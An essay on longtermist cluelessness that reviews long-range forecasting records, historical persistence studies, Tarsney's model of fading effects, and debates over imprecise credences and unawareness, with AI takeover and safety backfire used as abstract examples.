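At 10 and 25 years, specialists in nuclear weapons easily beat a rule of always predicting no change. They also beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate, which nobody could have known in advance. When they gave a country better than even odds of acquiring the weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters, so they were not simply predicting proliferation more often. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage over other forecasters, although both groups beat the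 average rate.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* restates the same data as the probability that a forecaster rated a country that acquired nuclear weapons as more likely to do so than one that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. On 25-year forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89.

These figures are impressive for forecasts made at about one country a minute, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately asked about things that change slowly, and 65% of all the answers were zero. They attribute whatever success they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". For example, a person who followed the news in 1997 could already tell that North Korea was more likely than Sweden to build a nuclear weapon.

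Their results on nuclear war are more worrying for longtermists, who care most about events that have never happened. In 1997, specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. For the century to 2097 the two groups nearly agreed, at 40% and 42%, so even a perfect measure of their past skill would not narrow the estimate.

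### Why there is no longer record

Twenty-five years is short by longtermist standards, and *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, calls such forecasts medium-term. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for older and longer-range forecasts and found that most could not be graded. Many were too vague for anyone to say whether they had come true. Others were precise but practically impossible to check, sometimes because an agency had stopped measuring the relevant quantity. Few forecasters had given probabilities, and it was hard to judge how difficult their questions had been. Open Philanthropy commissioned another study to avoid these problems, but its results were also hard to learn from.

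Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so nobody can extrapolate a curve of accuracy over time to the year 3000 with any confidence. The two growth rates in the table already differ by a factor of 2.5, even though both come from slow-moving features of world politics over the same decades.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasting AI has been a harder test over a shorter period. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including specialists and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

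Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models did much better on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension than either superforecasters or specialists expected, and that superforecasters were furthest off. According to a machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from specialists. These figures need checking against the institute's own report, but they fit its ranking of the two groups.

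Recent forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated it, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd includes his own forecasts among those that were too slow. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

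One could reasonably trust superforecasters less about AI than their political record suggests, but a large gap in the evidence would remain. Whether early warnings about AI backfired depends partly on how many years of preparation they took away. Superforecasters misjudged the pace of AI over periods of only one to three years, and they didn't have to estimate how anyone's actions had changed that pace.

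### Predicting what an intervention does

Randomised trials are the clearest test of whether people can predict effects, because the control group shows what would have happened without the intervention. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how well 15 payments and psychological prompts would motivate people to work at a dull typing task. The experts' average forecast was close to the results, and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

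Forecasters did worse in a larger trial in a more realistic setting. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Of these programmes, 45% significantly increased gym visits while they ran, but only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks. Independent judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

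Experts can sometimes predict an intervention's effect, at least when they know the setting well and can pool their answers. Both trials were far simpler than a treaty on nuclear weapons or AI. Each had one measured outcome, thousands of participants and a result within weeks. Researchers can't run a randomized trial of such a treaty, because they have no identical worlds to compare.

Without trials, people can still make conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that even an accurate forecast may not show what the party's victory would cause. Voters might elect the party because the economy is already weakening, and then a crash would be more likely after its victory even if the victory didn't cause it. The best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary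 questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse. They have probably improved since then, but better conditional forecasts still wouldn't solve the problem of cause and effect.

Counting what happened after past interventions also does not solve the prediction problem, because the effects that matter are too small to detect this way. If a measure lowered the probability of some event from 10% to 9%, researchers would need about 13,500 cases with the measure and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. The world has about 200 countries, far fewer than that, and a single grant to prevent extinction might change the probability of extinction by far less than one percentage point.

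Nobody has scored a forecast of an intervention's effect on total value, because most of that value lies in the future and we can't observe what would have happened without the intervention. Longtermists can instead test whether an intervention advances a nearer goal, such as fewer nuclear-armed countries or more careful AI companies. But such a test supports a claim about total value only if progress on the nearer goal tends to improve the whole future, and sceptics dispute that it does.

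### What centuries-old events can show

History might provide the long-run evidence that forecasting records lack. Economists have linked the death rates of European colonists to the quality of today's institutions, medieval massacres of Jews to later support for Nazism, the slave trade to present poverty in Africa, and colonial boundaries to poverty in Peru. If these links are real, what people did centuries ago still affects how others live, and the effects of today's interventions might last as long.

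The economist Morgan Kelly doubts that the statistics can support this conclusion. In the first version of *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), he pointed out that places resemble their neighbours, so two hundred towns in two regions may provide little more information than two towns. Many things also vary steadily from north to south or from one continent to another, and any two of them will appear related even if neither affects the other. None of the 28 papers that Kelly discusses in VoxEU's *The standard errors of persistence* reported the standard test for similarity between neighbouring places.

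Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how badly this can mislead. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value. Neighbouring towns had similar values, but the two sets of values were unrelated. A common method that ignores geography should have found a significant link in about 5% of the simulations, but it found one in 38%. In one example, the method gave odds of 1 in 10,000 that such a strong link would arise by chance, but a tenth of the simulations produced one at least as strong.

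They then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 published studies. Simple controls for geography made 11 of the results statistically insignificant. With their full method, only two remained significant at the 5% level and two more at 10%. In two-thirds of the studies, at least one group of neighbouring places showed an effect opposite to the overall result. Kelly's earlier paper *Understanding Persistence* (2020) found that basic checks typically cut the effects in 25 such studies by more than half.

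Conley and Kelly stress that they are not disproving any individual study, and that the available data do not settle whether history's legacy is overwhelming or trivial. Neither longtermists nor their critics can therefore use these studies, or their failure, as good evidence of whether effects usually last for centuries or vanish.

Even a sound result of this kind would help longtermists less than it seems to, because these studies compare places with one another. If the regions that lost the most people to the slave trade are poorer today than their neighbours, that is evidence of lasting harm to those regions, but it doesn't show how the trade changed the welfare of the world as a whole. A lasting effect also need not be foreseeable. A colonial official who drew a boundary in Peru could have affected incomes centuries later without knowing it.

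### A model of how effects fade

Tarsney works out how long an effect would have to last for a longtermist intervention to be worth its cost. He supposes that a philanthropist can spend $1 million either on public health in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on preventing human extinction, which would slightly raise the probability that humanity is still alive in a thousand years.

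Later events may erase the difference an intervention makes, so that the state of the world no longer depends on what the philanthropist did. For example, another catastrophe may kill humanity after the intervention saves it, or another intelligent species may eventually take humanity's place if it dies out. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year.

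Let *p* be the increase in the probability of survival and *v* the value of each year in which humanity exists. The probability that no erasing event has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. The expected gain in year *t* is therefore *p* × *v* × e^(−*rt*). If humanity stays on Earth, which remains habitable for *T* years, adding up the gains over all those years gives

*p* × *v* × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

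Tarsney chooses cautious figures. He guesses that if everyone on Earth spent a thousand years working only on humanity's survival, they could raise its probability by at least one percentage point. The $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10^−14. He sets *v* at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, about what humanity has now, and *T* at 500 million years. Multiplying *p* by *v* gives an expected gain of 0.00012 years of healthy life for every year that the difference lasts.

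If an erasing event happens on average once in 10,000 years, *r* is 0.0001 and the total is 0.00012 / 0.0001, or 1.2 years of healthy life. Public health is then better by a factor of more than 8,000. If such events happen once in 100 million years, the total is about 11,900 years and preventing extinction is slightly better.

Other assumptions make the case for longtermism much stronger. If $1 million could raise the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the future contained 100 times as much welfare each year, preventing extinction would be the better use of the money even if an erasing event happened about every 170 years. Settling other stars makes an even larger difference, because the volume of space that settlers can reach grows with the cube of their travel time. In Tarsney's model of settlement at a tenth of the speed of light, one erasing event in 10,000 years leaves an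 expected gain of about 33,000 years of healthy life, instead of 1.2.

Nobody knows the true rate. Tarsney thinks it is below 1 in 100 a year but cannot rule out one so low that it hardly matters over the lifetime of the stars. Low rates make the future so valuable that even a small probability of one accounts for most of the expected value. In the settlement model, a 1% probability that the rate is one event in 100 million years is enough to produce an expected gain of about 45 trillion years of healthy life. Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well for anyone who simply maximises expected value, but that this may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous gains, which many people consider a fanatical basis for a decision.

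For the sceptics, the more important assumption is that *p* is positive. Tarsney notes that it could be negative, but reasons that nobody would choose an intervention to promote survival unless they thought it would. He also sets aside harmful side effects, because he takes the main dispute to be about whether anyone can predictably improve the far future. That is reasonable for his question, but it means that his model measures the value of a known improvement after allowing for the fading of its effects, and cannot help someone who doesn't know whether the intervention is an improvement.

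### Effects that fade and effects of unknown direction

Suppose the public health programme provides 10,000 years of healthy life now and also changes the probability of human survival by 2 × 10^−14, but nobody can tell whether it raises or lowers that probability. With Tarsney's figures for a humanity that stays on Earth, the total in years of healthy life is as follows.

| Average time until an erasing event | If the side effect helps survival | If it harms survival |
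|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 10,001.2 | 9,998.8 |
| 100 million years | 21,900 | −1,900 |

When the effect fades quickly, a donor can ignore it because it is so small that the programme is good whichever direction the effect takes. When the effect lasts, its direction determines whether the programme does good or harm. The distant effect is equally hard to predict in both cases.

Forecasting accuracy would decline over time in both rows, so studies that find a fall in accuracy after 25 years cannot show which row is closer to the truth. The ripples from a stone thrown into a pond soon die away, and a forecaster can then safely ignore the stone. But a tiny disturbance in the atmosphere can grow until it changes the weather weeks later, and forecasts then fail because its effects have become large in a direction that nobody can calculate.

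Longtermists cannot easily dismiss backfire risk by arguing that effects fade over time. Their own interventions are worth the money only if effects fade slowly, and in that case the effects of their mistakes last too. Those who aim at lock-in are looking for the effects that fade most slowly. A critic who prefers public health can appeal to fading more consistently, but has to be extremely confident that effects fade quickly, since a 1% chance that they fade slowly could make the expected distant effects far larger than the near ones.

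*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, an essay replying to DiGiovanni, accepts that effects beyond a certain point may be much larger than those before it, but gives another reason to ignore them, which is that nobody can use them to choose between options. This claim about which effects can provide reasons for action needs its own defence, because it would apply even if the donor knew that the distant effects would last for a billion years.

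Biosecurity, nuclear policy and AI safety are cases of complex cluelessness, in which there are reasons to expect the side effect to go in either direction and no track record for weighing them. If this were simple cluelessness, the donor could also disregard the side effect, because the two directions would cancel in expectation. Tarsney assumes that a rational person can still settle on a single number for *p* in the complex cases, and no forecasting tournament can test that assumption.

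## Imprecise credences and the refusal to rank interventions

The sceptics reject Tarsney's assumption. They think that when the evidence is thin and conflicting, a rational person may have a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and that a wide enough range gives no reason to prefer intervening to doing nothing.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against using ranges of probabilities, but first describes a case that shows their appeal. A stranger on the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Someone might say 18%, 54% or 91%, and the evidence doesn't favour any of these over the others. It seems natural to answer with a range, such as 10% to 80%. A cleverer person with a faster computer would do no better, because the problem is a lack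 of evidence.

### The representor and the maximality rule

A representor is the set of probability functions that represents a person's imprecise credences. Each function is one complete, precise way of weighing the evidence. Mogensen (2019), in the working-paper version of *Maximal cluelessness*, explains how such a set can rank options. Let *R* be the representor, and let EV(A, *P*) be the expected value of option A under *P*. The maximality rule is as follows.

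- A is better than B if EV(A, *P*) > EV(B, *P*) for every *P* in *R*.
- A and B are exactly equal if EV(A, *P*) = EV(B, *P*) for every *P* in *R*.
- If neither is better and they are not exactly equal, A and B are incomparable.

A person may choose any option unless some available alternative is better than it.

Suppose an AI safety project gains 10 units of value if it works and loses 8 if it backfires, and that nothing else can happen. If *q* is the probability that it backfires, its expected value is 10 × (1 − *q*) − 8 × *q*, or 10 − 18*q*, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

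| Probability of backfire | Expected value | Expected value with a sure bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | −2.6 | −2.1 |

The expected value falls to zero when *q* is about 0.56. If the evidence allows any *q* from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value is positive on some functions and negative on others, so the project and doing nothing are incomparable. If the evidence ruled out values above 0.5, the expected value would lie between 1.0 and 4.6. The project would then be better than doing nothing, though nobody could say by how much. Imprecision prevents a ranking only when the sign of the expected value differs between functions.

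A person with a single probability function could start from the same range and still reach a verdict. If she thought every *q* from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely, she would average them to 0.5 and value the project at 1.0. Someone with a representor does not average, because she has no reason to treat the values as equally likely or to weight them in any other way. She also does not expect more thought to narrow her range to a single number.

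The ends of the range are a weak point in this account. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, concedes that choosing two numbers is arbitrary too, and that real beliefs are vaguer than any set of probability functions, but thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. But in the example, a range that ends at 0.55 makes the project better than doing nothing, and one that ends at 0.56 makes them incomparable. Someone who can't say where her range ends may be unable to say whether she prefers the project to doing nothing.

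### Why a small bonus changes nothing

Now suppose the researchers will also write a useful textbook, worth 0.5, whether or not the project works. The project with the textbook is better than the project without it on every function, as the last column of the table shows. But its expected value still ranges from −2.1 to 5.1, so it remains incomparable with doing nothing. The project would be better than doing nothing on every function only if the guaranteed bonus were more than 2.6.

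Suppose a project is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, and adding a small bonus to it doesn't change that. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. It shows that the two options are incomparable rather than equally good, because if they were equally good, any bonus would make the project better.

Weak evidence has the same limited effect as a small bonus. DiGiovanni imagines someone who can't tell whether a pause in AI development would lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, and who gives some weight to an open letter supporting a pause. Nearly 34,000 people have signed the letter, and the total later reaches 40,000. A pause should now look slightly better on every function in this person's representor, but it may still look worse than no pause on the functions where it did before. In the safety project example, new evidence would have to bring the top of the range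 from 0.7 down to below 0.56, so it would have to be almost twice as likely to appear if the project works as if it backfires.

This also limits what research can achieve. DiGiovanni argues that studying only the tractable parts of a question is futile if the sign of the answer still depends on the intractable parts. A longtermist who spends years improving one estimate may have a better-informed representor but still be unable to choose.

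### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen compares the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on an average wish, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the bednets saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues in four steps that total consequences may still give no reason to prefer the bednets.

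1. Someone who cares only about doing the most good should count all the consequences of a gift, however distant.
2. On any reasonable probability function, almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from possible effects in the distant future.
3. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and ambiguous that the representor should include at least one function on which Make-A-Wish comes out ahead.
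4. Under the maximality rule, this person does not prefer the bednets. Other functions favour the bednets, so the person does not prefer Make-A-Wish either.

The third step rests largely on the disputes about population that Greaves raised. Saving children may or may not enlarge the population, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. Some studies find that births fall enough to offset the lives saved, while others find a smaller drop. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions, and either could change the risk of human extinction.

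Even a tiny change in extinction risk would outweigh saving one child. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a gift that saves one child does net harm if it also raises the risk of extinction by more than one in 10 million billion. Saving the child, although certain and important, is then too small a benefit to settle which option is better.

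Mogensen admits that he can't prove the third step. Philosophers have no accepted theory of how wide a representor should be. Credences don't always have to cover every chance the evidence leaves open. Suppose someone draws a coin from an urn in which each coin biased towards its black side is matched by another equally biased towards its grey side. The coin might have any bias, yet the right credence that it will land grey side up is exactly one half. Mogensen therefore relies on the intuition that the evidence about charity is much messier than this, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees.

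He does not insist on the maximality rule, but says he knows of no rival that is better overall. He is inclined to believe the usual view that bednets do more good, but does not know how to defend it without playing down the uncertainty. In his view, interventions aimed at the far future are in no better position, because nobody can observe whether they achieve their ultimate aims.

### Bets and money pumps

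The best-known argument against imprecise credences is that they allow people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Elga imagines two bets on a claim, for example, that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Elga explains in advance that both bets will be offered, then offers A and, immediately afterwards, B.

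If a person's credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A ranges from $12.50 to −$5, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. The maximality rule permits her to refuse each bet when it is offered, so she may refuse both and pass up the $5 that taking both would guarantee. Elga considers this plainly irrational.

A stricter rule could prevent it. She might, for example, bet as if her credence were 45%, the midpoint of the range. But if a ticket pays $100 when it rains, she would then have to value it at exactly $45. Evidence too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45% can hardly justify that price. Elga concludes that no acceptable rule connects imprecise credences with choices, and that perfectly rational people therefore have precise credences.

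Elga (2012) later withdrew part of his argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. He accepts that a person who always chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value would take both bets if she thought ahead, although that rule can also make her pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

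One way to do so is to treat the series as a single choice. On every function, taking both bets is $5 better than refusing both, so the maximality rule forbids planning to refuse both. But if she refuses A anyway, the money at stake in B is the same as if nobody had offered her A. She then has to count her earlier refusal as a reason to take B, which some philosophers find odd.

Money pumps create the same difficulty. Johan Gustafsson used them in 2022 to argue against incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked. Suppose a donor is about to fund the safety project with the textbook. She may switch to doing nothing, since the two are incomparable, and then to the project without the textbook, for the same reason. After these two permitted switches, she has something worse than she started with on every probability function.

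In his 2026 restatement, DiGiovanni answers that the money-pump argument assumes people must ignore how they arrived at each choice. A donor who remembers giving up the better version can refuse the last switch. The maximality rule permits the loss but never requires it, so the money pump is a weaker objection to her preferences than to preferences that compel every switch.

Even if Elga is right, his argument does not give longtermists a robustly positive project, because he says that the same evidence may permit more than one precise credence. One rational person might put the project's chance of backfiring at 0.5 and its expected value at 1.0, while another puts them at 0.6 and −0.8. Each can now choose, but whether the project's expected value is positive still depends on which permissible credence a person has.

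### What credences are for

These disputes depend partly on what a credence is. If it summarises how someone would bet, then betting in a way that gives up guaranteed money reveals a fault in the credences. DiGiovanni instead treats credences as judgements of how plausible the possible outcomes are, which people then use to make decisions. On that view, refusing both of Elga's bets may show that a person chooses badly, but it can't give her the evidence she would need for a precise judgement.

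The same disagreement underlies the objection that everyone has to choose something and so must have a best guess. Funding the project doesn't show that someone expects it to have better total consequences, because she may have chosen it for other moral reasons. DiGiovanni thinks such reasons could favour work against factory farming, but he doubts that they could justify most longtermist work, which is done for its distant consequences.

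### Whether best guesses do better

Other defences of precise credences appeal to results. One response to complex cluelessness is to estimate the total value of each option as well as possible and choose the highest. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, recounts that Greaves called this the "sceptical response" and Mogensen called it naive. Lewis defends it in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, arguing that people who give precise forecasts on hard geopolitical questions do better than chance, so similar guesses about which actions are best should be better than nothing.

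DiGiovanni replies that giving a range is not the same as choosing a number at random. Beating random guessing therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has beaten someone who gives a range. The usual scoring methods don't settle the comparison either, because they don't give a range a single score. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.3 to 0.7 could have a Brier score anywhere from 0.49 to 0.09, depending on which number in the range is used.

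He grants that precise forecasts may capture useful information in geopolitics, but nobody knows how far forecasting skill carries over to the distant future, where a difference in the third decimal place of a probability may decide whether an intervention's expected value is positive or negative. Any calculation showing that precise credences lead to better results in the far future also requires choosing a probability function first.

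Someone with a range of probabilities could still average to get a best guess, but the result depends on what she averages. Suppose the safety project backfires only if it provokes a rival and the rival's response then outweighs the benefits. If the evidence allows each of these two probabilities to be anywhere from 40% to 100%, the chance of a backfire is between 16% and 100%. The midpoint of that range is 58%, which makes the project's expected value about −0.4. But if she first takes the midpoint of each probability, 70%, the chance of a backfire is 70% × 70%, or 49%, and the expected value is about 1.2. DiGiovanni objects to averaging because neither method is better justified than the other.

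Michael Dickens's *Reasons to Act on Your Best Guess* (2026) defends best guesses without offering a formula for them. He wrote it for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an online event for replies to DiGiovanni. Dickens argues that people can have good reasons they cannot state. Mathematicians, for example, can often tell whether a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. He also rejects DiGiovanni's account of the open letter. He says he would learn something if it gained signatures faster than he expected. His opinion might keep wavering, but only because each bit of further thought moves it more than 6,000 signatures do. He would act on whatever credence he had when he stopped thinking.

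The letter doesn't refute Dickens, because DiGiovanni presents insensitivity to sweetening as a consequence of imprecise credences, not as an argument for them. The comparison with mathematics helps Dickens less than it seems to, because mathematicians and physicists can check their hunches, but nobody can check a hunch about the total value of the future. If his credence keeps wavering, the number he acts on depends on when he happens to stop deliberating, which DiGiovanni would call arbitrary.

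*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* starts from DiGiovanni's conclusion instead, arguing that we should be more confident that it is false than that all his premises are true. For example, it argues that we can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to make the world worse. DiGiovanni considers it motivated reasoning to infer what the evidence supports from a moral intuition, and he points out that other moral rules would still forbid starting the war.

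The example is a serious problem for his claim that no two actions are comparable. It is much less help to a longtermist choosing a grant, because someone could be sure that nuclear war would be bad in expectation and still have no idea whether a particular AI safety project would be good.

### How much imprecision is reasonable

Longtermists can also accept imprecise credences but deny that the range is wide enough to matter. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue this in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, without taking a position on whether credences should ever be imprecise. They estimate, cautiously in their view, that the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would then lower the total risk by 0.1% × 1%, or 0.001%. Using the smallest of their three estimates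 of how many people are still to live, 10^14, every $100 would save 100 lives on average.

Bednets could still save more lives per dollar on sufficiently pessimistic figures. If the chance of catastrophe were only 0.001%, and $1 billion prevented only 0.001% of catastrophes, every $100 would save 0.001 lives. Spending $100 on bednets saves roughly 0.02 lives, at about $4,500 a life. Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable representor contains a function on which work to reduce AI risk does so little, although they admit that this is "less clear" than the same claim about a single precise credence.

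A sceptic can agree with them about that function and still refuse to rank the options. All the figures they compare assume that the spending reduces the risk, by a lot or by very little, but the sceptic is concerned with functions on which it increases the risk. Suppose the spending either lowers the risk by 0.001% or raises it by the same amount. On their cautious figures, success is worth 100 lives per $100, so a function that gives backfire a 51% chance values each $100 at 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 100, or −2 lives. On their main estimate of the future population, success is worth a trillion lives per $100, and the same function gives −20 billion. A larger future population increases the expected loss on pessimistic functions as well as the expected gain on optimistic ones, so high stakes can't determine whether the spending has positive expected value.

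In discussing simple cluelessness, Greaves and MacAskill call it "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity". For most deliberate action, it is sensible to presume that success is more likely than backfire, since people who try to bring something about usually make it more likely. But the sceptic doesn't have to insist that backfire is at least as likely as success. Under the maximality rule, the sceptic needs only one reasonable credence function on which the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit.

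DiGiovanni lists several arguments that might justify including such a function. Techniques for controlling AI systems could speed up the race to build them more than they help alignment research. Public tests of what models can do might help companies improve the models more than they help governments regulate them. Even preventing an AI takeover could do harm if a human dictator would be worse. Safety researchers' role in developing RLHF and founding OpenAI is further evidence that safety work can backfire in these ways.

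Someone who has considered all these arguments might reasonably judge that the intended benefit still outweighs them, and leave the 51% function out of their representor. Without an accepted theory of how wide a representor should be, neither side can show that the other's is wrong. DiGiovanni's main reason for favoring a wide one is that the list of arguments is incomplete, because people are unaware of many possible outcomes of their actions.

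## Unawareness: outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni's case for very wide representors depends mainly on outcomes that nobody has thought of and outcomes that people can describe only vaguely. Uncertainty about these outcomes differs from the kind that probabilities usually measure.

### An incomplete list of outcomes

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She can release a moth that may eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus, or go on uprooting the cactus by hand. She is unsure whether the moth will eat the cactus, and she hasn't thought of the possibility that it will eat native plants and become a pest itself.

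Suppose, using made-up numbers, that eradicating the cactus is worth 100, a failed release is worth −5, and the conservationist gives the moth a 60% chance of working. Releasing it then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 5, or 58. More research on whether the moth eats prickly pear would refine her 60% estimate, but it would reveal nothing about native plants unless somebody thought to look. If losing the native plants is worth −500, a chance of more than about 12% that this happens makes the release harmful in expectation. The conservationist hasn't judged the chance to be lower than that, because she has never considered it.

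Steele and Stefánsson say a person has limited awareness when there are possibilities she couldn't take into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. She may be unaware of a possibility because she has forgotten it or because it is beyond the science of her time. Awareness can grow by expansion, which adds a possibility she had left out, or by refinement, which divides a possibility into more specific ones.

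Overlooked outcomes may also favour an action. The people who built Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 were not thinking about climate change, which is now one of the best reasons to prefer hydropower to coal. The moth that Australians released in the 1920s to control a cactus did eradicate it, although other imported pest controls turned out badly. Unawareness alone is therefore no reason to think an action is worse than it looks.

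People can often predict that they will become aware of new possibilities without being able to predict which ones. For example, even supporters of solar radiation management, a proposed technique for reducing climate change, admit that scientists cannot yet predict all its consequences. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a rational person can anticipate such discoveries without departing far from standard probability theory. Greaves and MacAskill compare overlooking a more specific outcome to not knowing which outcome will occur, and think that in both cases people can reasonably act on the expected values they have.

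DiGiovanni rejects the comparison because, unlike someone who is merely uncertain, a person who is unaware of the outcomes or knows them only in outline cannot say exactly which outcomes she is weighing against each other. She therefore has nothing definite to value.

### The three premises

DiGiovanni's June 2026 restatement has a normative, a conceptual and an empirical premise. The normative premise is that a person is justified in preferring one action to another only if she has reason to expect better total consequences from it. DiGiovanni explains this expectation by imagining an idealised version of her who could add up all the possible consequences of both actions. She must expect that this idealised self would give the preferred action the higher expected value.

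This standard is less demanding than it sounds, because she can form an expectation about her idealised self's verdict without knowing what it is. If she had exactly as much reason to think that her idealised self would value an action at any given amount as at minus that amount, she should expect its value to be zero. But if there are reasons both for and against an action, the balance of reasons has to favour it.

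The conceptual premise is that two actions are incomparable if our understanding is coarse enough, and the empirical premise is that our understanding is always that coarse. DiGiovanni intends both premises to apply to informal judgements as well as formal calculations.

The EA Forum held a competition for critiques of this argument, and *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026) invited entrants to ask DiGiovanni questions. One entry, *The Learning Trap*, observes that the normative premise assumes there are facts about which outcomes are better. The sceptic doubts only whether we can know them.

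DiGiovanni argues that we have positive grounds for expecting the missing considerations to be weighty on both sides, but no way to tell which side is heavier. The empirical premise therefore needs evidence about how people come by their ideas and how much detail those ideas contain. Some entrants took him to argue that we should suspend judgement because an unknown objection might exist, which would be a reason to doubt everything. He later corrected this misreading, among others.

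### From vague outcomes to a set of expected values

DiGiovanni models this by starting with hypotheses about the future, such as "misaligned AI takes over", and adding the catch-all to cover every possible world none of them describes. He then lists more specific versions of each hypothesis. In one version of the AI takeover, the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips, and in another it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe.

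He gives each specific version a definite value. But the evidence doesn't settle how likely each version is, so he uses a set of probability distributions. Each action therefore has a set of expected values, which he compares using the maximality rule.

Suppose the paperclip future is worth 0, a future under human control is worth 0.5, and the future in which the AI shares is worth 1, because an AI generous enough to share might also treat other beings well. One of DiGiovanni's distributions gives paperclips 80% and sharing 20%, which makes an AI takeover worth 0.2. Another reverses the percentages and makes it worth 0.8. Replacing the takeover with human control then gains 0.3 under the first distribution and loses 0.3 under the second. The probability of a takeover and the amount the intervention reduces it may be the same in both cases, so the difference in value comes entirely from the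 vagueness of "misaligned AI takes over".

Even the specific versions are rough sketches, because an AI could leave humans 1% of the universe in countless ways. The purpose of the calculation is to clarify what "better overall consequences" could mean for someone who knows her picture of the future is incomplete, and nobody has to carry it out before acting.

### A biased sample of ideas

One of DiGiovanni's two grounds for a wide range of expected values is that people don't encounter considerations at random. For example, a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds (conscious computer programs) may learn that her campaign might help misaligned AI systems take over by winning them human sympathy. It is unclear how many more objections she should then expect to find. To estimate that, she would need to know how likely she was to come across this one if the considerations she hadn't yet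 thought of were mostly objections, and how likely if they were mostly in her favour.

Several biases could affect which considerations a person thinks of. People who like to act may more easily think of reasons acting helps, while people afraid of blame or loss may more easily think of dangers. What a person thinks of also depends on what she happens to read, whom she talks to, and what the founders of her movement found interesting. Nobody has any information about what is happening in distant parts of the universe.

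Such biases can change which side the considerations favour overall. Suppose the campaigner has thought of ten equally weighty considerations, seven for the campaign and three against. If she was equally likely to notice either kind, about 70% of all the considerations probably favour the campaign. If she was three times as likely to notice favourable ones, the share is probably about 44%, and if she was twice as likely to notice unfavourable ones, it is probably about 82%. DiGiovanni argues that she can't simply assume the biases cancel out, because her reasons to suspect a bias in each direction may not be equally strong.

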